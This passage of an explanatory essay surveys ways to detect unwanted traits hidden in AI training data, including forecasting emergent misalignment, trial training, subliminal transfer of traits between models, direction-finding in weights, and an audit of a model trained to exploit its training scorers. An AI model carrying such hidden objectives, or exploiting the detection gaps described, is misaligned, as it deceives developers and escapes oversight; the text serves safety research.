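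This method doesn't require anyone to name the slant beforehand, but it would miss traits that can't be read from the text, and perhaps biases that the model shares and so doesn't flag as odd. It would also work poorly for slants in narrow contexts, since only about five of 10,000 random examples would be about technology companies and regulators. Sorting the corpus by topic first would put the relevant examples in the same batch.

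### Forecasting the effect of a corpus

None of these comparisons establishes whether a difference will change the trained model. Chen and colleagues, whose mixtures of good and faulty data appeared earlier, built a system to forecast this before training. GPT-5 examines a dataset of 1,000 examples, typically reading 100 to 200 of them, and reports what harmful patterns it finds and how common they are. A model then scores how consistently these patterns push towards each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines four numbers into a probability:

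- the score for the kind of misbehaviour in question
- the highest score for any kind
- how often that kind emerged in earlier training runs
- how often the model to be trained already behaves that way

They tested it on datasets it hadn't seen and on models stronger than those it had learned from. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, which means about 80% of the time it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour increased than to one where misbehaviour didn't. Leading language models that made the forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

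The forecasts of whether misbehaviour would emerge are useful for ranking datasets but too weak for accepting one. They were right 69.7% of the time when tested on equal numbers of cases where misbehaviour did and didn't emerge. In the original test set, it emerged in only about 22% of cases. At that rate, about six in ten of the forecaster's warnings would be false alarms if it is equally accurate on both kinds of case.

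Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove from 1,000 real training conversations. On multiple-choice tests, this filter left the least added misalignment in all four models, though it tied in one. Results were mixed when they compared it with removing the same number of examples at random. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the added misalignment was 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped.

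The forecaster needs the name of the misbehaviour in advance, so it can miss one that nobody has listed. It also relies on a model that reads the text, so it is unsuitable for traits that can't be detected by reading. Nobody has yet shown that it works on anything close to 2,000,000 examples.

### Trial training

The most direct test is to train a model on the corpus and see how its behaviour changes. To save money, the developer can use a small model or part of the corpus. Any training shifts a model's behaviour somewhat, so the developer should also train a second copy on reference data with the same prompts, as Gisler and colleagues did in their control condition.

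One pair of runs may not be enough. Kim and Choi used 8 to 28 pairs in each setting to separate the effect they were looking for from changes unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, which varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of that effect.

The trial model should have the same origin as the final one, because a small model from another family could miss a trait that passes easily only between related models. Even then, its results are an imperfect guide. Chen and colleagues found that their own system made more accurate forecasts than those based on how weaker models behaved after training on the same data. If Feng and colleagues are right, though, training a small LoRA add-on may reveal an unreadable trait that full training on the same sample would miss. The add-on could serve as a sensitive test, but some of its warnings would be about traits that the final model would never pick up.

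Trial training doesn't require anyone to find the fault in the data, but the developer still has to test for the right behaviour. Direct questions can miss even a known trait. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal when asked for a story. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that prefers emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Tests should therefore include everyday requests and related traits. They should also include prompts that resemble the training data, since models trained on insecure code looked almost normal on standard questions.

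Slants that appear only in narrow contexts are still hard to detect. A trial on 10,000 random examples would include too few of the regulator examples to have much effect, and a standard test might never ask about regulators. The developer could run separate trials on the topics that matter most.

### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use trial training to look for an unknown trait. They train separate copies of one base model on datasets for different tasks, all written by a single generator model. Each task changes the weights in its own way, but a trait of the generator should push them in the same direction in every run.

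The method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across the datasets. Suppose that in three runs the change along the trait's direction is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the change along a skill's direction is 0, 5 and 10. The skill's average is five times as large, but its variance is 16.7, compared with 0.0067 for the trait. The trait therefore scores 150 and the skill 0.3.

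The researchers then amplified the resulting direction in a trained model. When the hidden trait was a love of an animal, the model began to mention that animal in answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Removing the direction eliminated the preference and left performance on the tasks almost unchanged.

The method works without the name of the trait, but it requires access to the weights, a base model shared with the generator, and varied datasets. Egan and colleagues combined nine datasets at a time. For the invented corpus, the developer could group the clauses by subject and train on each group.

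The method is difficult to use on alignment data because it detects consistent behaviour, which a specification also requires. It always returns some direction, whether or not there is an unwanted trait. If every example is polite and candid because the clauses require it, the strongest result may be politeness or candour, and this could hide a slant. Comparing the result with that from a second generator working to the same specification might help, but nobody seems to have tried this. The experiments also tested only animal preferences in one model with small LoRA adapters, and didn't include traits that appear only in certain contexts.

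Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report a possible alternative that would audit the data before training is complete. They biased a teacher model by adding a known pattern to its internal activity. The weight changes that training on the teacher's output would cause were correlated with that pattern. However, the comparison required knowing the pattern in advance.

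People can also start with the trained model and work back to its data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue whatever it predicted the scoring systems used in training would reward, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using a mix of unusual prompts, analysis of the model's internal activity and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

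The teams knew they were looking for an objective, though not what it was, and the training documents openly described the scoring faults that the model had learned to exploit. Once a team suspected the answer, it could find supporting text with a search. The same kind of search would find the examples about regulators, but it would find nothing in a list of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls.
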